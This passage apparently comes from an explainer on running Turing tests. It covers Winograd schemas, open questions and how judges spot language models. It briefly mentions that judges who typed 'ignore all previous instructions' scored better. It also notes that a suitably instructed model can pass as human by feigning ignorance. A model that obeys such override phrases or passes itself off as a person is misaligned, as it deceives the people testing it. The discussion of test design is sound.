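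Winograd schemas, which researchers designed as an alternative to the Turing test, use the same idea. Each schema is a pair of questions in which changing a word or two reverses the answer. In one from *A Collection of Winograd Schemas*, someone pours water from a bottle into a cup until it is full, and the question is what was full. The answer is the cup. If "full" is changed to "empty", the answer becomes the bottle. Both versions mention the bottle first, so any rule based only on the order of mention gets exactly one of the two right.

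A judge should write new questions of this kind, because models may have seen published ones during training. It also helps to avoid word associations that give the answer away. Another schema in the collection asks whether Joe or his uncle is older, and a program could answer "uncle" because uncles are usually older than their nephews. The version that asks who is younger has the same problem, because the same association points to Joe.

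Questions without options avoid the problem. "Roughly how much does a toaster weigh?" has no last option to copy, and neither do Aaronson's questions about legs. Such questions would have exposed many older chatbots, but current language models answer them easily. A judge may now learn more from a question that most people can't answer, such as which of two obscure rivers is longer. A person will usually admit to having no idea, while a model may readily give the right answer. A model with suitable instructions can still pass as a person by pretending not to know.

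Judges in the tests by Jones and Bergen were most accurate in games where they said something strange, such as typing nonsense, or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions. Few judges tried either, and those who did may have been better judges anyway. In Finland, judges who relied on what they knew about language models' abilities and limitations were right more often than wrong, but this could be due to chance.

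Organisers of scripted tests have an easier job than judges in conversation, because they can choose every question in advance. They can counterbalance any "A or B" questions and score correctness separately from human-likeness. If a program is asked what it is and answers "a computer", they can then mark the answer as true but not human-like.
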